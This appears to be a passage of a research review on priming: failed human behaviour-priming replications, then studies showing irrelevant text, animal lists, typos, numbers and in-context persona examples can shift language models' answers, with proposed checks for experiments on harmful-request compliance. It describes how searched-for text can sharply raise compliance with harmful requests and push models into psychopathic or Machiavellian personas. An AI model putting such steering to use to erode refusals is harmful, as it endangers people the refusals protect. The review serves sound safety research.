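Defenders of behaviour priming rely mainly on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. In *On Priming Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues summarise their 2016 analysis of 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words related to an action or goal. The average effect size (d) was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model, and they judged that publication bias had inflated it very little.

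In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed 351 studies, including some that used primes other than words. They concluded that the effect is real and survives correction for bias. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a highly critical blog post, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It gives the average d as 0.37, or 0.29 after one of the corrections. But only three of the 224 research reports were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. The average in the preregistered studies was about 0.02. Three reports are too few to prove that there is no effect, but they are a poor basis for claiming that the effect is robust, since preregistered studies are the least open to selection.

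Money priming shows a similar pattern. Shanks and Vadillo cite Lodder and colleagues' meta-analysis of 246 experiments, which found an average effect of 0.31. Results were positive in 62% of the studies that were not preregistered, compared with 11% of the preregistered ones.

Shanks and Vadillo's own analysis concerns goal priming in workplaces and other everyday settings. An earlier meta-analysis by Chen, Latham and others reported an average d of 0.68 from eight field studies. Shanks and Vadillo revised the selection to 13 effects from 683 people, most of them in call centres, and found an average of 0.64. The smaller studies reported clearly larger effects, as would be expected from publication bias.

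They then estimated the average without the bias, and got results from −0.71 to 0.64 depending on the method. Simulations led them to prefer two methods. One gave 0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70. The other gave −0.71, though they attach no importance to the negative sign. After these corrections, the studies cannot rule out that goal priming has no effect at work, but they do not show that it has none. The dispute is only indirectly about words, because 12 of the 13 effects came from photographs, usually the same picture of a runner winning a race.

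Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, replied with a new average effect of 0.67 for field studies and 0.44 for all studies. They accepted that individual field studies have low power, since no company will hire extra staff to enlarge an experiment, but argued that a meta-analysis overcomes this by combining them. Combining studies reduces random error, but it can't remove publication bias, because the average of studies selected for positive results remains too high however many are included.

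Latham and colleagues also deny that they picked studies to suit themselves, and point out that the large field effect contradicted their own prediction. That is a fair answer, but publication bias is a more important concern. They had asked an outside researcher to look for it, and she found a negligible amount across all the studies. She did not examine the field studies separately, and Latham and colleagues call the possibility of bias there "self-evident".

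*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of social priming experiments, including studies of effects on thoughts and attitudes. Of the 18 replications that involved an original author, 12 succeeded, and the average d across the 18 was 0.40. None of the other 52 succeeded, and their average d was 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

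Low power can't explain these failed replications. The median replication had 126 participants, enough to detect the meta-analytic average effect (d = 0.33) nearly half the time. If that average applied to these experiments, 52 failures in a row would be practically impossible.

### Does the effect depend on the person and the setting?

Sherman and Rivers defend social priming research in *A Final Word on Train Wrecks* (2021). They concede that it had problems, as with most psychological research, but argue that repeating hand-picked experiments does not test the field systematically. Sceptics may well have chosen the findings they found least plausible. The replications are therefore better evidence about the famous results than about every possible effect of words on behaviour.

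Cesario and Jonas, in *Replicability and Models of Priming*, argue that a failed replication is informative only if the researchers understand what produces the effect. Otherwise they may change something that looks irrelevant but is essential. In the walking study, for example, "Florida" may suggest retirement to a student in New York but not to one in Brussels. Doyen and colleagues anticipated this problem and surveyed 80 people to choose replacements for some of the words.

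The effect might also depend on what a person wants. Weingarten and colleagues found larger effects when the words referred to goals that people valued. Engeser, Hagemeyer and Aarts (2018), in *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation*, looked for such a pattern in 191 German students. They flashed words about socialising too briefly for the students to notice, and followed each with a negative or a neutral word. Students who then finished a clicking task in time could enter a lottery for party tickets. An earlier study had found that the negative words made people slower, as if they cared less about the party.

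In the new study, the slowing was not statistically significant (d = 0.22). It was larger for students whose desire for company, measured by a questionnaire, was one standard deviation above average (d = 0.56) than for those one standard deviation below (d = 0.10). This difference was significant (p = 0.027), but one such result is weak support for the idea that priming depends on motivation. The support would be stronger if another team predicted the same pattern in advance and then found it.

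Appeals to person and setting can excuse any failed replication, because no two experiments are identical and a defender can always call some difference essential. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that all 52 independent replications, by more than 160 researchers, would have to have run into a condition that removed the effect. The results of those replications also varied no more than chance would produce. If the effect depended on the setting, at least some of the teams should have found it. Defenders could address this objection by stating beforehand who should show the effect and where, so that a failure under those conditions would count against their explanation.

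### Five checks for experiments on models

The words in these experiments were innocuous, like those in the kitchen paragraph, but the behaviour usually followed the word task directly, without intervening questions like those about train times. The experiments also tested people rather than language models, and none measured compliance with a harmful request. The failed replications don't show that such words have no effect on language models, because a prime can fade from a person's memory but usually stays in a model's context.

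Some of the old problems are easier to avoid with language models. A researcher can run the same conversation thousands of times, so low power is seldom excusable, and no experimenter's manner can influence the reply. But a researcher can also easily try many primes and report only the one that worked. If 20 word lists have no effect, the chance that at least one gives a significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The history of behaviour priming suggests five checks.

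1. **A matched control.** The old-age words included "lonely", "bitter" and "helpless", so Bargh and colleagues had to test separately whether they made students sad. A control text for a model should match the prime in tone and formality as well as in length and position. Otherwise a friendlier text might raise the compliance rate for reasons unrelated to the words under test.

2. **Many wordings of the prime.** Both walking experiments used the same list of words, and most of the field studies of goal priming used the same photograph. Results like these could depend on a peculiarity of one list or picture. In an experiment on a model, the researcher should write many different primes of each kind and check that the effect doesn't come from one or two of them.

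3. **Blind scoring.** The experimenters in Brussels saw students speed up when the sensors showed no such thing. Whoever decides whether a model has complied, whether a person or another model, should see the request and the answer but not the prime. If an answer mentions the prime, the researcher should remove that part before scoring.

4. **An analysis fixed in advance.** The researcher should decide beforehand which models, primes and requests to use, what counts as compliance and how many answers to collect, and should then report every comparison. Exploring first is fine as long as the final test uses new primes and new requests.

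5. **Independent replication.** Original authors succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts to repeat their findings, and other teams in none of 52. For a model, running the same code again is a weak test, because it repeats any mistake in the primes or the scoring. Another team should write its own primes and use its own judge. It also needs the original texts and the exact version of the model, since both Harris and colleagues and Belaus and colleagues asked for the original materials and learned that most or all of them no longer existed.

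## Animal lists and reworded stories that change a model's answer

Irrelevant text placed before a question often changes a language model's answer. Randomly chosen text changes the answer somewhat, and text that researchers select by search can reverse it almost completely. The most detailed evidence comes from *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, August 2026), which measured the effects of thousands of irrelevant texts on each model.

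### Irrelevant text before a forced choice

Each prompt consisted of irrelevant text followed by a question with two permitted answers. The three questions were whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model is conscious. Boix-Adsera and Tessler combined each question with four kinds of text, which gave 12 settings.

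| Irrelevant text | What varies | Options |
|---|---|---|
| A list of ten animals | The animal in each position | 200 animals, without repeats |
| A story of 20 sentences | The wording of each sentence | 10 paraphrases per sentence |
| The same story | Typing errors in each sentence | 6 versions per sentence, one of them correct |
| Metadata for a computer request | The value in each of 12 fields, such as region or priority | 6 values per field |

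The story describes a woman's morning walk along a tree-lined path. Each of its 20 sentences has ten wordings, which gives 10²⁰ versions with much the same meaning. The versions also appear in the same position and are roughly the same length, so each is a matched control for the others.

The main experiments used 16 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Phi and OLMo families. These models answered without first writing out any reasoning. In each setting, every model received 12,000 random versions of the text. The researchers calculated the log-odds of each answer directly from the model's probabilities.

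### Adding up the cues

Boix-Adsera and Tessler then fitted a formula that predicts the log-odds of one answer from the choices in the text:

ℓ̂(s) = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L).

In this formula, s is one version of the text, L is the number of places where it can vary, and sᵢ is the option in place i. βᵢ(sᵢ) is the amount that this option adds to the log-odds, and β₀ is the starting value. The formula has no terms for combinations of options, so a given wording of the third sentence always adds the same amount, whatever the wording of the fourth.

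This simple formula explained a median of 75% of the variation in log-odds (R² = 0.75) on random prompts that the researchers had not used to fit it. The figure was between 54% and 93% in nine out of ten cases. It was lower on average for typos and higher for metadata.

A smaller experiment measured how much combinations of animals matter. It used two possible animals for each of ten positions and tested all 1,024 resulting lists, for each of 16 different sets of animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effects of single animals accounted for 87.3% of the variation, and interactions between pairs accounted for another 9.5%. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. The main experiment estimated 2,000 effects for the animal lists from 12,000 prompts, so some of its unexplained variation may be estimation error.

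The animals' effects also held when the surrounding text changed. Boix-Adsera and Tessler reworded the sentence that introduced the list in 15 ways. Each rewording shifted the log-odds of "5", often substantially, but by about the same amount for every list. A comparison between two primes may therefore hold under a new wording even when the raw answer rates change.

### From 6% to 99.93%

The paper's most striking example uses a six-sentence version of the story, followed by the question about causing one harm to prevent five. With the original wording, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of 6%. Paraphrasing each sentence raised that probability to 99.93%. For instance, "She walked slowly along the winding path" became "She paced slowly over the winding way".

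In log-odds, this is a rise from −2.75 to 7.26, which is about 10 in total, or an average of 1.7 for each of the six sentences. If each sentence contributed equally, replacing them one at a time would raise the probability from 6% to 25%, 64%, 91%, 98%, 99.6% and finally 99.93%. The first three sentences would account for most of this increase, because the same rise in log-odds adds less to a probability that is already high.

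The shift of 1.7 in this example multiplies the odds of "yes" by more than five, a larger effect than Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest when they describe their cues as individually weak. Their description fits the longer texts better, since the effect of those texts usually comes from many small contributions.

The researchers also found a version that pushed the model the other way. It reduced the probability of "yes" to 0.000024%, about 12.5 log-odds lower than with the original wording. The story was equally irrelevant to the moral question in all three versions.

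### Random text and selected text

These extreme versions show how much someone can change the answer by searching for the right words. Accidental priming depends on how much the answer varies when nobody has selected the words, which is much less. On average, the gap between the highest and lowest log-odds the researchers could produce was about ten times the standard deviation among random texts.

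A simplified example shows why the ratio is so large. Suppose each of a story's 20 sentences has two possible wordings, one that adds 0.25 to the log-odds and one that subtracts 0.25. If the wordings are chosen at random, most of these effects cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √20, or about 1.1. Someone who knows the effect of each wording can choose the 20 that raise the log-odds or the 20 that lower them, for a total of +5 or −5. The gap between those totals is about nine standard deviations, and only about one random version in a million would reach +5.

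The effects of random texts can still vary enough to matter. By changing only the animals in the list, Boix-Adsera and Tessler got Qwen2.5-14B to choose either 7 or 5 with 99.3% probability. These results are 9.9 log-odds apart, so if the average ratio of ten applies here, the effects of random lists have a standard deviation of about 1 log-odds. For a model that is otherwise undecided, a list one standard deviation above the average would raise the probability of an answer from 50% to 73%.

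Even the random texts differ somewhat from ordinary conversation. A random version of the story with typos has errors in about five sentences out of six, and some of the paraphrases are odd, such as "A diminutive waterway was flowing in front". Real messages might have smaller effects because they contain fewer such oddities, or larger effects because their subjects vary, while the story's subject stays the same.

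### Which cues resemble word priming

The effects of some animal lists look like word priming. Qwen2.5-32B almost always answered "yes" to the moral question after a list that included wasp, rat, viper, locust and hornet, and almost always "no" after one with snow leopard, penguin, humpback whale and red panda. A plausible explanation is that the first list contains animals people often kill as pests, which makes harm seem more acceptable, though the experiment didn't test this. Similarly, Phi-4 said it was conscious when the list included chimpanzee, orca and dolphin, and said it was not when the list included python, hornet and locust.

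The metadata cues sometimes worked by repetition. When the priority field contained a 5, some models became much more likely to say they preferred 5 to 7. Induction heads or another copying mechanism could produce this effect without any association between different words.

It is unclear why typos change the answers, since they have no evident connection with morality or consciousness. In one example with Qwen3-8B, the probability of "yes" to the moral question was 97% after one pattern of typos and close to zero after another. Nearly all of the 20 sentences contributed to the difference, so no single misspelling was responsible.

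The four kinds of cue also differ in how well they carry over from one model to another. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested the two most extreme texts for one model on the other 15. In most pairs of models, each text favoured the same answer, especially when the models came from the same family. This agreement was clearly better than chance for animal lists and for some of the paraphrases and metadata, but not for typos. We would expect this if models learn similar associations with animals from similar training data, while misspellings affect each model differently.

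### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers couldn't read the probability of the final answer directly from such a model, so they collected one answer to each of thousands of random prompts and used those answers to estimate the cue effects. They then tested the most promising texts on fresh samples. The results below come from models that companies offer as a service and are based on 100 new answers for each text.

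| Model | Irrelevant text | Answer measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | "Yes" to being conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | Preferring 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typos | "Yes" to the moral question | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Themes of an essay collection | Disagreeing that the harm is right | 8% | 76% |

Reasoning evidently does not remove the effect. None of these 100 answers were used to choose the text, so the percentages are not inflated by selecting lucky results. However, the researchers first selected settings in which a model gave both answers reasonably often, because measuring a shift takes far more samples when one answer is very rare.

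The GPT-5.6 Sol experiment is the closest to lexical priming because its cues were ten ordinary words with moral or emotional associations. The words appeared in the prompt as themes of an essay collection, and the model then judged whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five. It disagreed that this is right in 76% of cases after a list that included "mercy", "sacrifice", "injury" and "violence", and in 8% after one that included "harmony", "courage", "kindness" and "havoc".

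Both lists contain kind and unpleasant words, and neutral themes such as "astronomy" and "cuisine" also appear, so the lists don't follow a simple rule. The result shows that the researchers could use cue effects estimated from 6,000 random lists to construct two lists that differ by 3.6 log-odds. It doesn't show that kind words make a model more reluctant to accept harm.

For GPT-5.6 Terra, the gap between the two patterns of typos is 2.7 log-odds. If this gap is also about ten times the standard deviation among random texts, a pattern one standard deviation more favourable than average would raise a probability of 50% only to about 57%. This estimate is rough because Boix-Adsera and Tessler established the ratio on models that do not reason before answering.

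### The distance from these answers to a refusal

None of the outcomes in these experiments was a refusal. The models had to choose between two short answers, and even the reasoning models did so in at least 98% of their replies. The innocuous text came immediately before the question in the same message. A list of animals might have less influence if several unrelated exchanges separated it from the question.

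Priming is also unusually likely to affect the answers to these questions, because a model has little reason to prefer 5 to 7 and the moral question has defensible answers on both sides. Unlike a plainly harmful request, both questions resemble the open-ended sentences in which Misra and colleagues found the clearest priming.

Suppose a model complies with a particular harmful request once in a million attempts. If refusals were as sensitive as the answers in these experiments, a typical random text with an effect of 1 log-odds would raise the compliance rate to about three in a million, which would be practically undetectable. A text selected to add 10 log-odds would raise it to about 2%, which would matter to a developer whose model receives many such requests. *Model Hypnosis* doesn't establish that refusals are this sensitive, but the example shows why the difference between random and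 selected text matters for safety.

### Numbers that change a favourite animal

Related research uses numbers as primes, following a finding about training. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can come to prefer owls after training on number sequences from another model that prefers owls. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) then asked in *It's Owl in the Numbers* whether a number could have the same effect without any training.

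Researchers told Qwen2.5-7B in a system message that it loved a particular number, then asked for its favourite animal. With the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. With 087, "owl", which also started at 1%, became one of the five most likely tokens. The method worked for 12 of the 18 animals they tried. It is called subliminal prompting because the number has no obvious connection with the animal.

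Here the number is part of an instruction about the model's character, because the system message tells the model that it loves the number. The template that later researchers used goes further, adding that the model thinks about the number all the time and should "imbue" its answers with that love. A phone number or a price in an earlier message is incidental by comparison, since no such instruction comes with it.

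Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and found that even randomly chosen ones could change a model's favourite animal considerably. Accuracy on truthfulness, however, differed by less than two percentage points between the best and worst numbers. To show that 23 has a special link with cats, a researcher therefore has to compare it with other numbers, not only with a prompt that contains no number.

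### The token-entanglement hypothesis

Zur and colleagues proposed that the effect comes from the way a model turns its activations into words. For every token in its vocabulary, the model has a fixed list of numbers called an output vector. To score a token as the next word, it multiplies the token's output vector u by the activations h of the last layer, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

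score(token) = u · h.

If the vectors for "owl" and "087" point in similar directions, the two tokens are entangled, meaning that any change in h that raises the score of "owl" will also raise the score of "087". Zur and colleagues argue that some entanglement is unavoidable because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens while h has only a few thousand entries, too few for every token to have a direction independent of the others.

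This argument has two gaps. Vectors with thousands of entries can be nearly independent even when there are too many vectors for all of them to be completely independent. With 4,000 entries, the similarity between two random directions, on a scale from −1 to 1, is typically only about 0.016. Strong entanglement would therefore have to come from training, not simply from the vectors having too few entries. The formula also explains only why a model about to say "owl" gives "087" a higher score, not why reading "087" earlier in the context should make the model say "owl".

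*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the transfer of preferences through training, which the hypothesis was originally meant to explain, does not need token entanglement. It depends on a small number of tokens at which models with different preferences would have made different predictions. Entanglement could still explain the effect of numbers in a prompt.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested that effect on 56 animals with the small model Llama-3.2-1B. For each animal, they divided its probability after a prompt containing "you love" and a number by its probability after an empty prompt, then kept the highest ratio among the numbers they tried. The ratio exceeded 1 for 52 animals, but when they subtracted the probabilities instead, only 41 showed an increase. A ratio above 1 always means a positive difference,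 so the two counts must come from different comparisons. Both counts are also weak evidence for links between specific numbers and animals, because the empty prompt is a poor control and the best of many numbers will often look effective by chance.

Their comparison of two versions of the model is more informative. The ratio exceeded 1 for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-trained model, but for only one in the base model. The output vectors of the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.979. Similar output vectors are therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the model may also have to treat "you love" as an instruction. Chauhan and Shah suggest testing a neutral sentence that merely mentions the number, which would be the most relevant experiment for accidental priming.

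### Swapping internal states between two prompts

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, September 2026) tested the entanglement hypothesis on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, using 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. If entanglement explained the effect, the numbers whose output vectors are most similar to that of "owl" should raise the probability of "owl" the most.

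The similarity of the vectors correlated only weakly with the effect of the numbers. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8B model and 0.108 in the 70B model, which corresponds to about 3.5% and 1.2% of the variation. The decline from the 8B to the 70B model appeared in 14 of the 18 animals and was larger than chance would readily produce. Output vectors may contribute to the effect, but they leave nearly all of the differences between numbers unexplained.

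Velmurugan also examined where in the model the number determines the answer. The method uses two prompts that differ only in the number, which we can call the donor and the recipient. While the model processes the recipient prompt, Velmurugan replaces the activations at the last token, just before the animal's name, with those from the same layer of the donor prompt. All the other tokens still come from the recipient prompt. The model then completes its calculation, and a formula estimates which of the two prompts the answer follows:

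z(after the swap) = α + β·z(donor) + γ·z(recipient).

Here z measures how strongly the model favours one animal over the other 17, and α is a constant. β is near 0 if the swap made little difference, while a value near 1 means the answer follows the donor, so the copied activations already contain the information needed to choose an animal. Velmurugan estimated β from 128 pairs of numbers, using each number in a pair once as the donor and once as the recipient.

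| Position of the swap in the model | β in the 8B model | β in the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the way through | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Halfway | 0.038 | 0.773 |
| Three quarters | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| About 90% | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| About 97% | 0.974 | 0.984 |

The coefficient has to approach 1 near the end, because the model reads its next word from the activations at the last token. The models differ at the halfway point, when the 70B model has gathered most of the number's influence at the last token but the 8B model still has to collect it from earlier tokens. When Velmurugan matched the donor's results with the wrong number, β stayed close to zero, so the effect depends on the particular donor rather than on the disturbance from swapping.

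"Earlier" here means earlier as a share of the model's depth. The 70B model has 80 layers and the 8B model has 32, so halfway through the larger model is 40 layers in, more than the smaller one has in total. Velmurugan also compared the two with exactly eight layers left, and the larger model still had a higher β (0.948 against 0.592).

These results count against an explanation based on output vectors alone. In the larger model, the similarity of the vectors predicted the answer less well, and the activations at the last token determined it sooner. The experiment doesn't identify which features of those activations matter, and two models from one family are too few to establish a general trend with size.

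Researchers could also use the swap to study refusals. They could copy activations from the kitchen conversation into the records office conversation, just before the model answers the fraud request, to find the layer at which the prime begins to affect the reply. This would only be informative if the two conversations had already produced different compliance rates.

### An effect that came from the length of the numbers

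Llama treats a number of up to three digits as one token, but the Qwen3 models split it into separate digits. To calculate the probability of "087" in Qwen3, you have to multiply the probabilities of its three digits. Velmurugan calculated such probabilities for two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and tested whether the numbers that an animal makes more likely also make that animal more likely.

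In both Llama models, the two effects had a weak positive correlation (0.109 in the 8B model and 0.085 in the 70B model). Among three-digit numbers in the Qwen3 models, the correlation was about −0.05 in both cases. These results don't support the idea of a link that works in both directions. They are still consistent with the finding about 23 and "cat", because a number can change the favourite animal without the animal making that number more likely.

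The link seemed to return when Velmurugan combined numbers of one, two and three digits and used the average log-probability per digit, which gave positive correlations of 0.097 and 0.233. After accounting for length, the correlations fell to −0.049 and −0.032. Short and long numbers differed in both their averages and their effects on the animals, which produced a correlation across the whole set even though numbers of the same length showed no positive relationship.

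Studies of refusals could have the same problem, because a refusal is often much shorter than a helpful answer. A researcher who measured a prime's effect by the average log-probability per token of prewritten refusals and answers could mistake differences in length for differences in compliance. Researchers can avoid this error by having the model write its own replies and counting how many comply.

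## Example answers that gradually change a model's persona

Boix-Adsera and Tessler's formula adds up the effects of separate cues, but it doesn't explain why a cue has its effect. In *Belief Dynamics* (November 2025, revised March 2026), Bigelow and colleagues offer an explanation based on a Bayesian account of in-context learning, which treats text as evidence about what kind of character is speaking. They tested the account by filling the context with answers that fit an undesirable or unusual persona.

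### Up to 128 answers in character

Each question asked the model whether it would make a given statement, and the answer had to be "Yes" or "No". The researchers used five datasets of 1,000 questions each. Three cover harmful personality traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, which are not necessarily harmful but which post-training makes rare. In each dataset, "Yes" fits the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

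The context contained 0 to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant's answers all fitted the persona. The researchers then added a new question and read the probability of the fitting answer directly from the model. They tested 25 context lengths, with 100 random selections of examples at each. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which were all trained to follow instructions and are small by current standards.

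The first few examples usually made little difference. The probability then rose quickly as it passed 50% and levelled off near 100%, forming an S-shaped curve. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern but needed only a few examples to match the persona.

### Where the curve comes from

Let c be the persona, c′ the alternative (any behaviour that doesn't fit the persona) and x the context. Bayes' rule then gives

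log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)].

The log posterior odds of the persona equal its log prior odds before any examples plus the log-likelihood ratio of the context. Bigelow and colleagues call p(c|x) the model's belief in the persona and assume it equals the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

They calculate the last term by assuming each answer that conflicts with a persona lowers the log-probability of the context by a fixed amount. All N examples fit c and conflict with c′, so the evidence for c should grow in proportion to N.

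Real models learn less from each further example. Earlier research had found that a model's error on the nth example, measured by the negative log-probability of the answer, falls towards a floor roughly as A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Bigelow and colleagues treat this as the amount of evidence that the nth example contributes, and add up the contributions:

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A/(1−α)] · N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α).

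If α is 0.5, four times as many examples provide only twice as much evidence. An ideal observer who regarded the examples as independent would give the hundredth as much weight as the first, so this discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The researchers added it to match how models behave, which may be because later examples partly repeat what earlier ones established.

### Where steering enters

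The full equation has one more term, for steering:

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log prior odds, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The steering direction is the usual difference in average activations, taken between answers that fit the persona and answers that don't.

They derive the term a·m by assuming that the model represents the persona along a single direction d. The log-odds then contain the product d·v, where v is the activations. Adding m·d to the activations changes this product to d·v + m‖d‖², so the log-odds shift by the same amount whatever the context.

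Bigelow and colleagues conclude that steering changes the prior and that examples supply evidence. Their experiment can test whether the two effects add on the log-odds scale. The equation alone can't establish that steering changes the prior, because a constant shift could equally represent an extra piece of evidence.

For each model and dataset, the researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to 725 averages, one for every combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 context lengths. They repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicted their results from the rest. The correlation between predicted and observed held-out probabilities, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and almost the same for the other two models.

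This is strong evidence that the two influences add together, but it has two limitations. The equation predicted results at new steering strengths for a persona it had already been fitted to, not the curve for a new persona. Many of the probabilities also lie close to 0% or 100%, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The number of examples needed to make the answer that fits the persona the more likely one is harder to predict, but the correlations for it were still 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

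The additive pattern did not hold under very strong steering, when the answers moved towards 50% even after long lists of examples. Steering had no clear effect in another small model, Phi-4-mini.

### A worked example of tipping

With no steering and the invented values b = −5.9, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the log-odds after N examples are −5.9 + 1.5√N.

| Examples | Log-odds of the persona | Probability of an answer that fits |
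|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.9 | 0.3% |
| 1 | −4.4 | 1.2% |
| 4 | −2.9 | 5.2% |
| 9 | −1.4 | 19.8% |
| 15 | −0.09 | 47.7% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 83.2% |
| 64 | 6.1 | 99.8% |

If the software always picks the more likely answer, the model switches to the answer that fits the persona when the number of examples goes from 15 to 16. The sixteenth example adds only 0.19 to the log-odds of that answer, whereas the first adds 1.5 but raises its probability by less than one percentage point.

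Setting the log-odds to zero gives the tipping point for any amount of steering:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

In the invented case, steering that adds 1.5 to the log-odds moves the tipping point from the sixteenth example to the ninth, and subtracting 1.5 moves it to the twenty-fifth. An innocuous prime that slightly changed the log-odds could have the same kind of effect, and a researcher would be most likely to notice it in a conversation already close to tipping.

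### How much evidence an innocuous word carries

The log-likelihood ratio of a text is a sum over its words. Each word contributes the logarithm of its probability under the persona, given the words before it, minus the logarithm of its probability under the alternative persona, given the same words. A word that both personas are equally likely to use at that point contributes nothing, which is probably the case for most words in the paragraph about the community kitchen.

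Many words that are each weak evidence of a persona can still add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 words in a text are each 5% more probable under a persona that complies with harmful requests. Each word adds only 0.049 to the log-odds, but together they add 2.4, which would raise a compliance rate of 1% to about 10%.

That is the most favourable case, because it treats every word as independent evidence. Once a paragraph contains "welcome" and "share", the word "open" is less surprising under either persona and distinguishes less between them. If the evidence grew only with the square root of the number of words, the same 50 words would add 0.34 and raise the rate to 1.4%. Any words that favoured the other persona would make the increase smaller still.

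The words also have to distinguish between personas that respond differently to the harmful request. A warm assistant can refuse to help with fraud as firmly as a brusque one. "Welcome" and "share" may be more common when a warm character is speaking, but they would raise the compliance rate only if the model had learned to associate warmth with complying with such requests. The kitchen paragraph also comes from the user, so it is mainly evidence about the user, whereas the examples in *Belief Dynamics* were the assistant's own answers.

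Those examples, which came directly before the final question, were far from innocuous because they displayed the trait it measured. The model also only had to answer "Yes" or "No" about a statement, not help with a harmful request. The experiment can therefore help us reason about the kitchen paragraph, but not estimate its effect.

### Averages, and a persona chosen in advance

Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than individual runs. An average can change smoothly even when each run changes abruptly. If each selection of examples switched the model completely from one answer to the other, but after a different number of examples, the average over 100 selections would still be S-shaped. A prediction that the model switches after 16 examples could therefore be right on average but wrong for most individual conversations.

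The researchers also chose the persona beforehand and knew which answers fitted it. With an innocuous paragraph, nobody knows which concept the words might be evidence for, and a defender of the Bayesian account can always invent one afterwards. For example, the typos in *Model Hypnosis* drastically changed moral answers, and a defender could propose that people with a certain moral outlook typically make those misspellings. The account is testable only if it predicts the relevant persona before anyone measures the effect.

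Other papers question whether in-context learning is Bayesian. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the original mathematical result applies to an ideal predictor with clearly distinguishable concepts, not to arbitrary prompts. Falck, Wang and Holmes, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), tested a property that Bayesian learners must have. If a model predicts heads with 60% probability and then generates further coin tosses itself, it has learned nothing new, so its later predictions should still average 60%. The models' predictions held steady on short sequences but drifted on longer ones.

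### The same evidence in another form

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested the idea of evidence more directly. They gave models either a sequence of 64 coin tosses or a sentence stating how many had come up heads and tails. They then added new tosses, measured how far the prediction moved, and used this to calculate how many new tosses the old information was worth. For an ideal observer, it is worth 64 tosses in both cases.

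Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion weights, the sequence counted for 20 to 53 tosses and the sentence for 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses. The old information then counted for 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Two recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also came close to 64. Without written reasoning, the way a text presents evidence can matter as much as the amount, which makes it hard to calculate the effect of a prime from likelihoods alone.

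Li and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of steering. Steering that acts throughout the text, as in *Belief Dynamics*, adds a constant that new evidence doesn't remove. The other kind is a single change to the activations at the end of the coin record. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, sixteen new tosses removed most of this change's effect, but a neutral passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. In a larger Qwen model with a different architecture, the effect lasted about as well as that of real tosses. In one test, 40% of the effect remained after the sixteen new tosses, compared with 29% for a real record.

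If a prime's effect resembled that single change, the questions about train times in the kitchen conversation would not weaken it, but text that pointed to a different persona would. Coin tosses are very different from refusals, so this is only a hypothesis to test.

### A task in a single vector

The equation describes how behaviour changes with the number of examples, but not how the model stores what it learns from them. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that one set of activations can hold much of this information. A typical prompt was "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". The researchers copied an intermediate layer's activations at the last arrow into a prompt containing only a new word and an arrow.

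They called these activations a task vector. Across 18 simple tasks, the vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of the full demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a task vector, accuracy was 10–20%. The vector could also override demonstrations in the context. After examples that turned verbs into the past tense, a vector for adding "-ing" made the model add "-ing" 95% of the time.

All of these tasks had one-token answers. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector works like a single demonstration blended from the originals. They predicted that task vectors would therefore fail on mappings too complex for one demonstration to convey, and confirmed this in practical models. Adding several vectors improved the results.

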